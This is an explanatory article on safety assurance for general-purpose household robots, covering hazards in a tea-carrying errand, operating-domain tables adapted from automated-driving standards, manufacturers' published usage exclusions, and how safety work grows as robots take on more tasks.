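# Safety Assurance for General-Purpose Household Robots and the Limits of Their Operating Domains

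## What household robots are and how their safety is assessed

A household robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and does physical work in a home partly on its own. Nearly all household robots in use do a single job, such as vacuuming a floor or mowing a lawn. Since 2025, a handful of companies have begun to offer or test general-purpose robots, which take a request in ordinary words and try to carry it out with arms and hands. Safety assurance means providing evidence that such a robot will not cause unacceptable harm. The evidence normally holds only for stated conditions of place, people, objects and tasks, which engineers call the robot's operating domain.

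A robot vacuum cleaner is fairly easy to assess because it can do little. It rolls along the floor, weighs a few kilograms and cannot lift, pour or open anything. Its maker can list the ways it might hurt someone (a person trips over it, it drops down the stairs, the brush catches a child's hair) and expect those hazards to be much the same from home to home.

Arms and learned skills do not by themselves lengthen the list of things a safety assessor must check. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the French company Gobano Robotics ran a folding robot for 18 hours in an industrial laundry and claimed a success rate of 99.5 percent. The robot only took white towels from a heap and folded them, so the list for it is still short.

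A generalist robot accepts open-ended instructions and attempts many different tasks with one control system. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) similarly define it as an AI system with a body that takes in a task instruction and data from several kinds of sensor and acts to change the world. Their example is a home robot that cooks, cleans and does repairs. Such a robot needs some strength. NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, weighs 30 kilograms and can lift more than 68, according to *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). How a generalist robot might hurt someone depends on what the household asks it to do, which the maker does not know when the robot leaves the factory.

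### One request, step by step

Suppose someone on the sofa tells a household robot "bring me my tea", and the tea is in a mug on the kitchen counter. Older robots use separate programs in sequence to recognise objects, plan, and drive the joints. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single neural network, the vision-language-action model (VLA), is replacing these programs. A VLA turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Some systems also use a separate language model to split a long request into short ones for the VLA. The robot in this example is one of them.

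The robot first uses microphones to pick up the spoken request, which software turns into text. Cameras supply images, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's position. Errors can occur even at this stage. If there are three mugs on the counter, the robot may take yesterday's cold one or, more seriously, one in which somebody is soaking a paintbrush. Steam or a shiny worktop may throw off its estimate of the mug's position by a centimetre or two, enough to make it push the mug over. The counter may also hide a toddler on the floor from the cameras.

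The planner then produces a list of steps: go to the kitchen, find the mug, grasp it, carry it to the sofa, and hand it over. Errors at this stage are mostly omissions. The planner cannot tell from the words "bring me my tea" that the mug is full to the brim, that the person asking has a baby asleep on their lap, or that the speaker is three years old.

Each item on the list goes to the VLA as an instruction. Li and colleagues divide the network into three parts. A visual encoder cuts the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a string of numbers. A language backbone, which is a large language model, combines these numbers with the words of the instruction and, in some systems, the position of the arm. An action decoder turns the result into a movement command, such as a velocity for the hand or a torque for each joint. The whole network is a policy, π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l), which gives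 the probability of each possible action a at time t, given the instruction l and everything the robot has observed up to time t.

Most VLAs learn by imitation. People operate a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network to make the actions they chose as probable as possible. This objective contains no measure of harm, so the robot will carry tea only as carefully as its demonstrators carried things in similar situations. Even if no demonstrator ever encountered a brim-full mug with its handle against the wall, the network still outputs a movement. Makers can add safety training, and Li and colleagues survey several ways to do it.

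Timing is another source of error. Some VLAs compute a chunk of future actions from a single observation of the scene to make the motion smoother. While the robot carries out those actions, it relies on outdated information. A robot that moves at one metre per second and observes the scene twice a second travels half a metre between observations, and a cat can get underfoot in less than that distance.

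Last, a fast controller turns the commands into motor currents. The movement can still go wrong at this stage. A wet mug can slip, a worn joint can lag, and a grip that suits china can crush a paper cup. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that sensibly plans to pick up a bag of chips and succeeds, but crushes the chips. They also describe robots whose movements contradict their reasoning. An inspector who reads "carry the mug slowly and keep it level" in a robot's plan therefore still has to find out what the arm will do.

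Small error rates add up over the steps of a task. If bringing the tea takes ten steps and each succeeds 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the errand succeeds about 90 times in 100. Real steps are not independent, and Li and colleagues emphasize the worse case, in which one early mistake in perception affects many later actions. For example, a slightly crooked grasp at the counter can leave the mug tilted all the way to the sofa.

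### Harm, hazard and risk

Many failed errands have nothing to do with safety, such as when a robot gives up and leaves the tea on the counter. To sort the failures, engineers use terms that the international standard ISO 12100 defines for machinery in general. Harm is injury or damage to health, and for a home robot it makes sense to count damage to property as well. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as hot tea, a moving arm, or a 30-kilogram robot that could topple. It is a hazard even if nothing goes wrong. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability.

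Some invented numbers make the combination easier to see. Suppose a robot carries four hot drinks a day and spills one in a thousand, or about one and a half a year. If one spill in ten lands on somebody, the household can expect a scald roughly every seven years. A household might tolerate that rate, but a maker with 10,000 of these robots in homes would face nearly 1,500 scalds a year. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) does a similar calculation, in which a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Most of those mistakes would be harmless in a living room, so measuring the risk also requires working out what each one could do. A lid on the mug lowers the probability of a scald, and letting the tea cool for ten minutes lowers the severity.

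Robotics has long dealt with hazards that engineers can express as positions, speeds and forces. Sinha and colleagues define physical safety in this tradition, as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states, and they credit this definition with decades of progress on strong mathematical assurances. The definition is of little help with semantic hazards, which depend on what things are and what they are for. A mug of hot tea, at the same height and speed, is safe to hand to an adult but dangerous to hand to a two-year-old. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of peanuts served to someone with an allergy and a blanket left on a space heater. They think nobody could write a complete list of rules against such hazards. They also see no clear line between physical and semantic safety, since a robot that misunderstands what a heater is for can start a house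 fire.

A maker also has to decide whose behaviour to plan for. Intended use is the use described in the information that comes with the product. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, such as a child riding on a vacuum cleaner or someone hanging a wet coat on a robot's arm while it carries tea. The boundary is less clear for a generalist robot, because if the maker invites owners to ask for anything, it is hard to say which requests count as misuse. Sinha and colleagues describe cases ranging from a user who tries a mildly unsafe request to see whether the robot will comply, through people who stumble on dangerous behaviour by phrasing requests unexpectedly, to an attacker who wants to hurt a particular person. Makers can at least easily foresee that some users will be curious or phrase requests oddly, even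 if they cannot predict the exact wording.

After identifying the risks, the maker reduces them in a fixed order. The first step is to remove or weaken hazards through design, for example by making the robot's arm lighter. The second is to add protective measures, such as a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes close. Instructions and warnings come last and address the remaining risks. Design comes first because a light arm is safer even if a sensor fails or a guest who has never met a robot hasn't seen the warnings.

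Memo, a home robot made by Sunday Robotics, has examples of both design and protection. It stays upright if someone cuts its power, its arms give way when a person pushes them, and software caps its speed. But design reaches its limits sooner for a generalist robot than for a vacuum cleaner, because many of the hazards come from the tasks people request. Engineers can make the arm lighter, for example, but a robot asked to serve hot tea still has to carry a liquid that can scald someone.

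Assurance gives other people reasons they can inspect for believing that a robot is safe. A robot that has carried a family's tea for a year without a spill may well be safe, but the family has little evidence to show a neighbour with a different kitchen and a crawling baby, because nobody recorded how full the mugs were, who was in the room, or how often the robot nearly dropped one. An assured claim comes with its conditions, its evidence and the reasoning that connects them, so that a regulator or a buyer can look for flaws in it.

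### The market in late 2026

Single-purpose machines still make up almost the whole market. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, up 37 percent (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, press release, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). It also counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids (above 140 centimetres), which their makers intend for commercial and professional work. The federation notes that most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need a remote human operator. Its figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry. The humanoid figure is probably already out of date, since Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 shipments for 2026.

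The most substantial recent results from real homes concern laundry. In autumn 2026, Sunday Robotics put its Memo robot into 20 homes that were new to it, on the schedule announced in its *Sunday's Series B* (2026). Over several weeks, Memo did 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 garments, with no extra training for each home. No remote operator took part for 99.8 percent of the working time, and the company reported no hardware failures, according to the journalist 周 (2026) in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*.

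This is impressive robotics but weak evidence of safety. An assessor can infer little from a share of running time, because a scald takes about a second, and 121 jobs are too few to reveal a rare accident. The task is also forgiving, since a robot that drops a shirt usually damages nothing, as the roboticist Ayanna Howard pointed out in 凤凰网's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026). The robot can also stay in one spot while a person brings the clothes, so it avoids most of the furniture, pets and children it would meet on the way to the sofa.

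1X is more open about relying on people to help operate its robot. It opened orders for NEO in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised that the robot would fetch items from the first day. According to 1X's order page, *NEO*, early owners get "basic autonomy" and, for complex tasks such as laundry, a company expert who supervises the robot remotely at scheduled times. Notebookcheck noted that 1X had not specified which functions would work without help, and DeGeurin describes a person in a VR headset controlling NEO as it attempts chores. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, 1X's California factory is in full production, and the company plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026.

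A safe record under remote control is weak evidence that the same robot is safe when acting alone. The remote operator takes over the work of the planner and the VLA and makes different errors, such as those caused by delayed video or a narrow view of the room.

LG and Weave Robotics have humanoids on sale to early adopters, DeGeurin reports. Weave's Isaac 1, designed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms, costs $7,999, or $449 a month (PYMNTS, *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*, 2026). The cheaper Nori A3, which owners can customise, costs $1,688 (Ghoshal, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, 2026). An owner who teaches a robot a new task may have it do something its maker never tested.

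Figure says its humanoid robot, Figure 03, can recharge through its feet by stepping onto a wireless stand at home. When the company presented the robot in 2025, The Decoder found no price and no independent demonstration, and called its handling of toys, pets and cramped kitchens unproven. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla has pushed back its target for delivering its Optimus humanoid to customers to late 2027, citing problems with hands, durability and AI.

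Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots to be part of daily life in "5 to 10 years". Three years ago he would have said "Probably not in my lifetime", and two years ago, maybe ten years. His estimate has changed a lot in a short time and could change again, in either direction.

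## What an operating domain is and how one is written for a home

A self-driving taxi may be safe on dry city streets but not on a snowy mountain road, so its developer claims safety only for stated conditions. In automated driving, these conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), the model for a household robot's operating domain. The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, the engineering society SAE International's vocabulary of driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, repeats it. The ODD is the operating conditions for which engineers have "specifically designed" a driving system or one of its features. These can include the environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

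ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts such conditions into three groups. Scenery covers what stays in place, such as zones, lanes, junctions and road surfaces. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. An ODD can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another, for example by allowing 80 km/h in dry weather but only 50 km/h in rain. The boundaries have to be objective, so "good visibility" is too vague.

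ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from two other domains. The target operational domain is everything the vehicle may encounter where its owner deploys it, and the current operational domain is what surrounds the vehicle at a given moment. For a household robot, the target domain is one family's flat with everything and everyone in it. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so the vehicle needs a fallback for when it leaves its ODD. ISO also recommends tests outside the ODD, because people may misuse the system there.

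In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins says that once the conditions are written down, the developer must show that the vehicle operates safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the evidence for safe operation is too weak, Hawkins advises restricting the conditions further. Fraunhofer's *Narrow frame provides safety* gives the example of a car that leaves its ODD, drives to a nearby parking lot and waits for instructions. A household robot that finds a cat at its feet while holding a full mug of tea has no equivalent place to go. It might stand still with the mug level, or put the mug down on the nearest table.

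### How a domain differs from a purpose, a map or a dataset

Intended use is the idea closest to an operating domain. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) adopts a definition in which intended use describes how an operator will deploy a vehicle, including the ODD and any measures that reduce risk. "Fetches drinks for adults in private homes" states a purpose but not whether the floor may be wet. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) limit the NEO humanoid to "personal, domestic use only" and set no conditions on floors, light or the people present, though the terms of sale, which a buyer accepts later, may add some.

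A robot's reachable workspace is the volume its hands can reach, which depends on its joints and the length of its arms. It describes what the robot is able to do, as do the figures 1X gives for NEO, which can carry 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and walk at 1.4 metres per second. A robot with those abilities could perhaps carry a pan of boiling soup past a crawling baby at full walking speed, but that doesn't mean it could do so safely.

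A mapped or fenced area is closer to an operating domain, since every domain includes a place. Fraunhofer describes an automatic parking feature whose operational design domain is simply a fenced campus. In a home, the risk of carrying tea through the kitchen and living room changes when someone mops the floor or a toddler crawls in, but a boundary drawn around those rooms on a map stays the same.

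A model's operating domain is also different from its training data. A robot trained on thousands of kitchens may still be unsafe in many of them, and some safeguards, such as a speed cap, work in rooms unlike any training image. Hawkins uses the ODD to check whether a dataset covers the conditions that matter, and every dataset would pass that check if its contents defined the domain.

The maker has to publish a robot's operating domain because outsiders cannot work it out themselves. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, points out that a vehicle's operational design domain depends on its technology and business model, and that no third party can determine all of it by testing. A family that tries a robot for a month will learn even less about its limits than a test laboratory would.

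### A domain for one hot drink

Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse list of conditions and adding detail only where it affects how the vehicle behaves. Whoever writes the list then checks whether it is sufficient and keeps revising it while the system is in use. The table below applies this method to a robot that carries one hot drink from the kitchen counter to a side table next to the sofa. The figures are invented to show the format, and a real manufacturer would have to justify each one. Ending the task at the side table is already a restriction, because the robot doesn't have to hand anyone a hot mug.

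| Attribute | Condition | What the robot can sense | What the owner must guarantee | What nobody can check in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Level and dry, no sill above 1 cm | Slope, sills, large puddles | No recent mopping or waxing | Exact grip on the stretch ahead |
| Light | At least 100 lux (a lit hallway), no low sun in the cameras | Brightness and glare | Lamps stay on | Whether a bulb is about to fail |
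| Clutter | Clear path 90 cm wide | Width of the path, furniture, large toys | No thin cables or loose rugs | What has rolled under the sofa and may roll out |
| People | Adults only, recipient seated | People in view | Children behind a closed door, guests aware of the robot | Whether someone is about to stand up |
| Pets | None on the route | Animals in view | Pets shut in another room | Whether an overlooked cat will bolt |
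| Container | One mug with a handle and a lid, 300 ml at most | Shape, handle, total weight | Lid closed, contents drinkable | A hairline crack in the handle |
| Temperature | Drink no hotter than 60 °C at pick-up | Outside of the mug, with a thermal camera | Ten minutes of cooling | Heat of the liquid once the lid is on |
| Robot state | Battery above 30 percent, no faults, hand empty at the start, 0.5 m/s at most | Battery, known faults, speed, grip | Clean fingers, no home-made accessories | Wear that has not yet caused an error |

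Floor fits ISO's scenery category, light fits environmental conditions, and people and pets fit dynamic elements. Container and temperature have no obvious counterpart, because what a car carries usually has little effect on its safety.

Temperature is the hardest row to check. A thermal camera measures surfaces, and the outside of an insulated mug can be at room temperature while the tea inside is hot enough to scald. The lid makes a spill less likely, but it also makes the domain harder to check because it hides the level and heat of the liquid. The robot can weigh the mug by the load on its joints, but it cannot work out how full the mug is without knowing its empty weight.

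The conditions must also hold for the whole trip. At half a metre per second, a robot needs 16 seconds to cover eight metres. In that time, a toddler walking at one metre per second can reach the robot from the far end of most flats, so the robot must do more than check the room before it sets off.

Some rows depend on each other. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a robot arm carrying water had to stop suddenly. With a controller that didn't account for the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. With one that did, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. The test covered a single trajectory with a fixed arm, so the numbers will not transfer to a robot that walks or rolls, but they suggest that a speed limit should depend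 on how full the mug is and how close people may come. At half a metre per second, a robot could travel up to seven centimetres further in the extra 0.14 seconds, which matters if someone's knee is five centimetres away.

A table like this can also miss hazards that come from how things are connected. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot may be familiar with both objects, and its arm may have a clear path, but moving the lamp drags the pitcher off the table. For driving, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends describing complex domains with ontologies, which record how things relate to one another, because tree-like lists are too simple. For the tea, a useful relation would be "the mug stands on a cloth that someone can pull".

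Hawkins warns that very detailed domains can become too large to handle. If each of the eight attributes in the table had only three possible values, there would be 6,561 combinations. A robot that carries four drinks a day would need about four and a half years to meet every combination, even if none repeated.

The last column of the table is the hardest to defend because neither the robot nor the owner can confirm the facts in it, however careful they are. The maker can still reduce the harm those facts could cause. For example, if the lid stays shut when the mug falls, a crack in the handle leads to a broken mug but probably not to a scald.

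### What makers already exclude

Companies that sell home robots publish parts of an operating domain, usually in their safety warnings. Several of them rule out something close to the tea errand. The temi is a wheeled robot with a tray, and temi's *Safety Warning* forbids owners to put hot drinks, open containers of liquid, or flammable or fragile objects on it. The floor must be dry and flat, and owners must clear it of small objects before the robot navigates by itself. People and animals must stay at least two feet (60 centimetres) from the moving robot, and children under 13 may use it only under adult supervision.

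Amazon's Astro is another wheeled robot. *Safety & Compliance Information for Astro* limits the load in its cargo bin to 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and rules out open cups. Amazon calls the robot unsuitable around children under three and small pets, and gives small parts that a child could choke on as one reason. It also excludes homes with low steps between 3.5 and 10 centimetres high, and floors with loose clothing, papers or cords on them. Some homes with an Astro probably have loose paper on the floor at times.

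Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) exclude use of the four-legged robot in homes or near children, except where its documentation provides for it. Even a robot that only cleans floors has restrictions. *Safety Information*, from the manual of a robot vacuum cleaner, limits it to household floors free of liquids and sticky substances, at temperatures between 0 and 40 °C. The owner has to pick up cables and fragile items and keep children and pets at a safe distance.

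The evidence for NEO is second-hand. *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop*, an article in the newsletter Artificial Corner, reports that 1X has built several layers of safety systems into the robot to stop it from picking up anything heavy, hot or sharp. If so, picking up a freshly made cup of tea is outside NEO's operating domain. What counts as heavy is unclear for a robot that can lift more than twice its own weight.

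NEO's reported exclusion of hot things is harder to implement than temi's. The temi has no arms, so a person has to put the drink on its tray, and that person normally knows the drink is hot. A line in the manual is enough if people read and obey it. A humanoid such as NEO picks up the mug itself, so it needs a way to recognise heat, which is an unsolved sensing problem for robots with hands. Its maker has to provide one and show how often it fails.

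Most of these exclusions are instructions, so they work only if people follow them. Amazon explicitly makes the user responsible for operating Astro only in suitable surroundings, and for making sure bystanders know about the robot and have been trained in how to behave around it. Few families will train visitors such as plumbers the way a factory can train everyone who walks past a machine.

### Can anyone draw a boundary around a home?

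There is a serious argument that nobody can write a satisfactory operating domain for a home, because homes are not standardised, they change every day, lay people manage them, some of the facts that matter are invisible, and each task needs its own domain. If all of this is true, any domain wide enough to be useful will contain conditions that no one can confirm. The natural reply is to restrict the domain further, as Hawkins advises for cars. A maker can restrict it by house, task, object or the people present. This reply answers some of the premises better than others.

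**Homes are not standardised.** Engineers build roads to common rules, so a developer can look up how wide a lane is and what a stop sign looks like. Building codes cover stairs and wiring, but not how a family arranges its furniture. Amazon relies on an existing standard when it restricts its Astro robot to flooring that complies with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). But the act's accessibility rules apply mainly to public buildings, and few owners will know whether their floors comply.

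Restricting the domain to particular houses is a good way to handle the variety between homes, though it adds to the maker's costs. Sunday Robotics planned to begin its test programme for the Memo robot with 50 households (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). A company can visit 50 homes, measure the door sills and turn down the ones with sunken living rooms. At two hours a visit, 10,000 homes would take about ten person-years, which is a modest cost per robot if each one sells for $20,000.

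Homes change every day, so a survey of one starts to go out of date when the surveyor leaves. Tsai and colleagues list changes that a robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog should be able to handle. If a chair moves into its path, the robot should go around it or stop. If the floor has less grip than expected, it should compensate or stop. If a new request arrives while it is still holding the drink, it should put the drink somewhere secure before starting the new task.

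Careful wording of the operating domain can allow for changes in a home, which choosing suitable houses does little to address. If the condition is "a clear path 90 centimetres wide", it is still usable after someone rearranges the furniture because the robot can measure the path on the day, whereas a condition based on "the layout recorded at installation" is not. Careful wording does not solve the problem of changes that leave no visible trace, such as a newly polished floor.

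**Lay people manage homes.** The operator of a fenced campus can pay someone to keep the gates shut, but in a home, the person in charge of the robot's surroundings may be a tired parent, a teenager or a guest who has just let the dog in. A maker could sell only to households of adults without pets, where lay management would be much less of a problem except when grandchildren visit. That would exclude everyone else, including many of the families who would most like help with chores.

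Excluding children on paper also fits badly with what safety engineers expect of such robots. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots (ISO, 2014), describes machines that serve their users "irrespective of age or capability", and covers reasonably foreseeable conditions as well as the intended purpose. A toddler in a family home is easily foreseeable. A robot that reliably recognises toddlers and does not carry tea when one is present would be a better solution than an exclusion in the manual.

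**Some relevant facts are invisible.** Heat is the standard example, but roads have hidden facts too. Drivers know that ice can look like wet asphalt, and Hawkins mentions ice and water as conditions that can change a car's stopping distance. Restricting which objects the robot may handle can help a great deal. A maker could sell a mug with a latching lid and a thermometer that sends readings to the robot, and have the robot carry hot drinks only in that mug. The temperature of the tea would then move from the last column of the table to the list of things the robot can sense.

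This is probably the best reply to any of the five premises, and the owner gives up little more than the use of a favourite cup. But it works only for hidden facts that someone has thought to measure. A robot can't learn from a special plate, for example, that the guest about to eat from it has a peanut allergy.

**Each task needs its own domain.** A room bright enough for carrying a cushion may be too dark for carrying soup. Driving has the same problem, and Fraunhofer describes the usual solution, giving each feature of a car its own ODD. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) extends this approach to general AI models. It argues that their risks are hard to evaluate because they have no ODD, given how many applications are possible, and proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. A household robot would similarly have a list of permitted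 tasks. It might carry drinks in the special mug, fold laundry and load the dishwasher, each within its own domain, and refuse everything else.

A menu makes the work manageable by giving up much of the robot's generality. The menu would also keep changing. 1X advertises that NEO will gain new abilities as owners use it, and every new task brings hazards that the old domains did not cover. Under ISO 34503, a fully automated car that can drive everywhere has an unlimited ODD, and the standard is mainly for vehicles with limited ones. A robot that its maker offers for any chore in any home would also have an unlimited domain, and the maker would need evidence covering that whole range of chores and homes.

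Li and colleagues also cast doubt on task menus. They think the safety problems of household robots come less from the kinds of task than from homes being unstructured and full of people. This seems right about cats and toddlers, which get in the way whatever the robot is carrying. It is less convincing about hazards such as hot tea, because a robot that never handles hot liquids cannot scald anyone with them.

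Restrictions also add up. Suppose the maker's survey turns down one home in five. In the homes that pass, suppose no child or pet is nearby for half of the requests for tea, and half of the remaining drinks are in the special mug. The robot would then accept one request in four in those homes. These figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. Owners whose robot refuses three requests in four will be tempted to shut the dog out of sight, tell the robot that the child is asleep, or return it to the shop.

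Tsai and colleagues propose a standard they call open-world safety, under which a robot may fail at its task in an unfamiliar situation but must still not harm anyone. This allows a maker to write two domains, a narrow one in which the robot delivers the tea and a much wider one in which it may fail to deliver the tea but does not spill it on anyone. The wider claim is easier to support because the robot can satisfy it by standing still or putting the mug down. However, Tsai and colleagues assume that faulty task software cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot has enough information, time and control to take a safe action. These assumptions are also operating conditions, and a robot holding an insulated mug of unknown temperature, with a cat between its feet, may not have enough information to meet them.

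## Why each added task widens the set of possible failures

A maker that gives each chore its own operating domain might expect safety work to grow in step with the menu, so that 20 chores take twice as much work as ten. Four premises suggest that it grows faster:

1. A new task brings new objects, tools and sources of energy.
2. Many hazards come from combinations of things that are harmless separately.
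3. The physical effects of a task remain after the task ends.
4. Safeguards designed for earlier tasks may not cover the new one.

If all four are true, the maker has to check a new task against everything the robot already does, as well as by itself.

### What comes with a new task

Carrying tea involves one hot liquid, and cleaning the hob adds burners, a gas or electricity supply, a wet cloth and a cleaning spray. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18 household tasks in text and planted hazards in the rooms, such as dirty plates, expired food and metal spoons in the microwave. The average number of hazards was 2.4 for covering lamps, 10.3 for cleaning the stove burners, 11.7 for making coffee and 20.2 for making breakfast. These figures give an idea of how much an assessor has to consider for one chore, but they do not measure how dangerous real kitchens are,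 because the hazards were planted.

Farag and colleagues define each hazard as an action, the objects involved, and the properties of those objects that make the action dangerous. For example, wiping a burner is safe unless the burner is hot, which creates a fire hazard. Some objects are dangerous only near each other. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a set of tests for robot arms, includes watering a plant near a power strip and lighting a candle near flour. In 10 of its 23 set-ups, the robot can do the task safely only if it deals with a hazard, for instance by moving the power strip first. A maker that approved the watering can and the power strip separately would miss the danger of using one near the other. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* argues more generally that engineers can determine the hazards only by considering a system's abilities,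 surroundings and tasks together.

A kitchen can't be reset between tasks the way software can. Tsai and colleagues point out that finishing, cancelling or switching a task doesn't undo what the robot has already done. The rooms that Farag and colleagues simulated had, on average, about five hazards that could occur during the task and about seven that could occur after it, such as a stove left on or a fridge left open. Gemini 3 Pro, the best planner in their test, was fairly good at staying safe during the task, but 62 percent of its unsafe plans were unsafe because of a hazard they left behind.

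How well a safeguard works depends partly on what its designers had in mind. A rule against picking up mugs hotter than 60 °C works well for drinks but does nothing about a cloth on a burner. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that modifying a learned component may require additional protections in its guards, the parts that check what it does. The problem arose before today's robot models, in a European project that developed a home-care robot for fetching and carrying from 2010 to 2013. The project's safety report, Kronreif's *Methodology of safe HRI*, noted that learning new objects and ways to grasp them "might include additional risk".

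Sinha and colleagues think that automatic guardrails for a generalist robot may also have to be "safety generalists", with an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's range of tasks. If so, the maker would have to assure two general-purpose systems, the robot and its guardrails.

### Counting the pairs

Since one task can affect the next, one way to see how the possible failures grow is to count ordered pairs of different tasks. Order matters because a robot that cleans the hob and then carries tea may have greasy fingers, while one that carries the tea first may leave a full mug beside a burner. With n tasks there are n(n − 1) pairs, so doubling the number of tasks from 10 to 20 more than quadruples the pairs, from 90 to 380. The eleventh task adds 20 pairs, because it can come before or after each of the other ten, and the twenty-first adds 40. Sequences of three different tasks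 grow faster still, from 720 with 10 tasks to 6,840 with 20.

The 380 pairs do not yet account for different objects, people and rooms. If each pair could involve three kinds of object, three groups of people and four rooms, there would be 13,680 situations. Test designers usually avoid this multiplication by changing one thing at a time. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a test suite for robot arms, turns 200 household tasks into 1,000 scenarios by adding four variants of each task, each of which changes a single factor, such as the room or the position of the objects. If those four factors could change together, with one alternative for each, every task would have 16 versions and the suite would have 3,200 scenarios. Changing one factor at a time makes the cause of a failure easy to identify, but it misses hazards that arise only when two factors change together.

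The number of pairs shows how many situations to consider but does not measure risk. Most of the 380 pairs pose little danger, such as folding towels and then dusting a shelf. Cleaning with bleach and then with ammonia could carry more risk than 300 other pairs combined, because the two chemicals produce a toxic gas when mixed.

A robot that does 30 tasks a day switches tasks 29 times, whether it can do ten different tasks or 20. With more tasks to choose from, though, each pair comes up less often. If the switches are spread evenly, a household sees each of the 90 ordered pairs possible with ten tasks about every three days, but each of the 380 possible with 20 tasks only about every 13 days. Experience with each pair therefore accumulates more slowly, which adds to the number of trials an assessor would want.

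A new task can even lower the risk. A robot that learns to mop up spills removes wet patches that it might otherwise slip on while carrying tea, and a robot that learns to carry soup may take over from a person whose shaking hands could spill it.

### Physical and semantic hazards

The kinds of hazard a task adds matter more than their number. Sinha and colleagues place hazards on a spectrum from physical to semantic, with two axes: how much the judgement that something is unsafe depends on context, and how much time passes between the unsafe act and the harm.

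Positions and speeds are enough to recognise that a robot's arm is swinging into someone's face, and the harm is immediate. Recognising the danger of a blanket left on a space heater takes more than positions and speeds, and the fire may start an hour later. Sinha and colleagues also give the example of a request to "clean the kitchen", where the user expects, without saying so, that the robot will not mix bleach and ammonia.

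The two axes often go together, though there are exceptions. Another of their examples is an uncut blueberry, which is a snack for an adult and a choking hazard for a one-year-old. Recognising the hazard depends entirely on context, yet the child can choke within seconds. A mug that stands two centimetres over the edge of a counter is the opposite case. Measuring the overhang takes only a camera and no knowledge of mugs, but the mug may stay there until someone brushes past it in the evening.

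Delayed harm explains much of why tasks interact. If an act causes harm within a second, a test of that task has a good chance of showing it. But if a robot picks a blanket up off the floor and leaves it on a heater, the harm may take an hour, and by then the robot is doing something else. A test that ends when the blanket is off the floor records a success. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept its simulation running for five seconds after each task succeeded. In the tasks about the final state of the scene, 52 percent of runs broke the safety condition, for example because an orange rolled off its plate. Five seconds is still far too short to detect slower harms like that of the blanket on the heater.

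Some delayed hazards are also hard to sense. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot that cannot smell and so cannot tell that milk has gone off before serving it. They leave open whether one set of methods can handle the whole spectrum or whether physical and semantic hazards will need separate ones.

### A caught cord and a dirty cloth

Tsai and colleagues separate several ways a robot can fail when it moves a lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot may not notice that the cord connects the lamp to the pitcher. It may notice the connection but wrongly predict what will happen when the cord tightens. Or it may predict the fall correctly and still drag the pitcher off the table, because the prediction doesn't limit its movement. If the robot cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle, it should look from another angle or ask.

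One suggested test uses pairs of scenes in which the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same and only the route of the cord changes. If the robot lifts the lamp in exactly the same way in both scenes, it has not taken the cord into account.

Luo and colleagues studied a similar problem in 27 of their simulated tasks, where the object the robot had to move was in a stack, supported something else, or contained something that could fall out. In one, the robot had to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle was resting on the can. Depending on the robot model, 88 to 96 percent of runs went wrong because the robot moved the object before making the arrangement safe.

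The researchers also tried a longer instruction, which explained that the can was holding up the bottle and that the bottle had to move first. Averaged over the four models, the failure rate in these tasks barely changed, from 92 to 91 percent, while task success across the whole benchmark fell from 34 to 22 percent. Missing the connection therefore cannot fully explain the failures, since this instruction stated it. The models may also be bad at following long instructions. Luo and colleagues built every scene around a hazard, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary kitchens, where such arrangements are uncommon.

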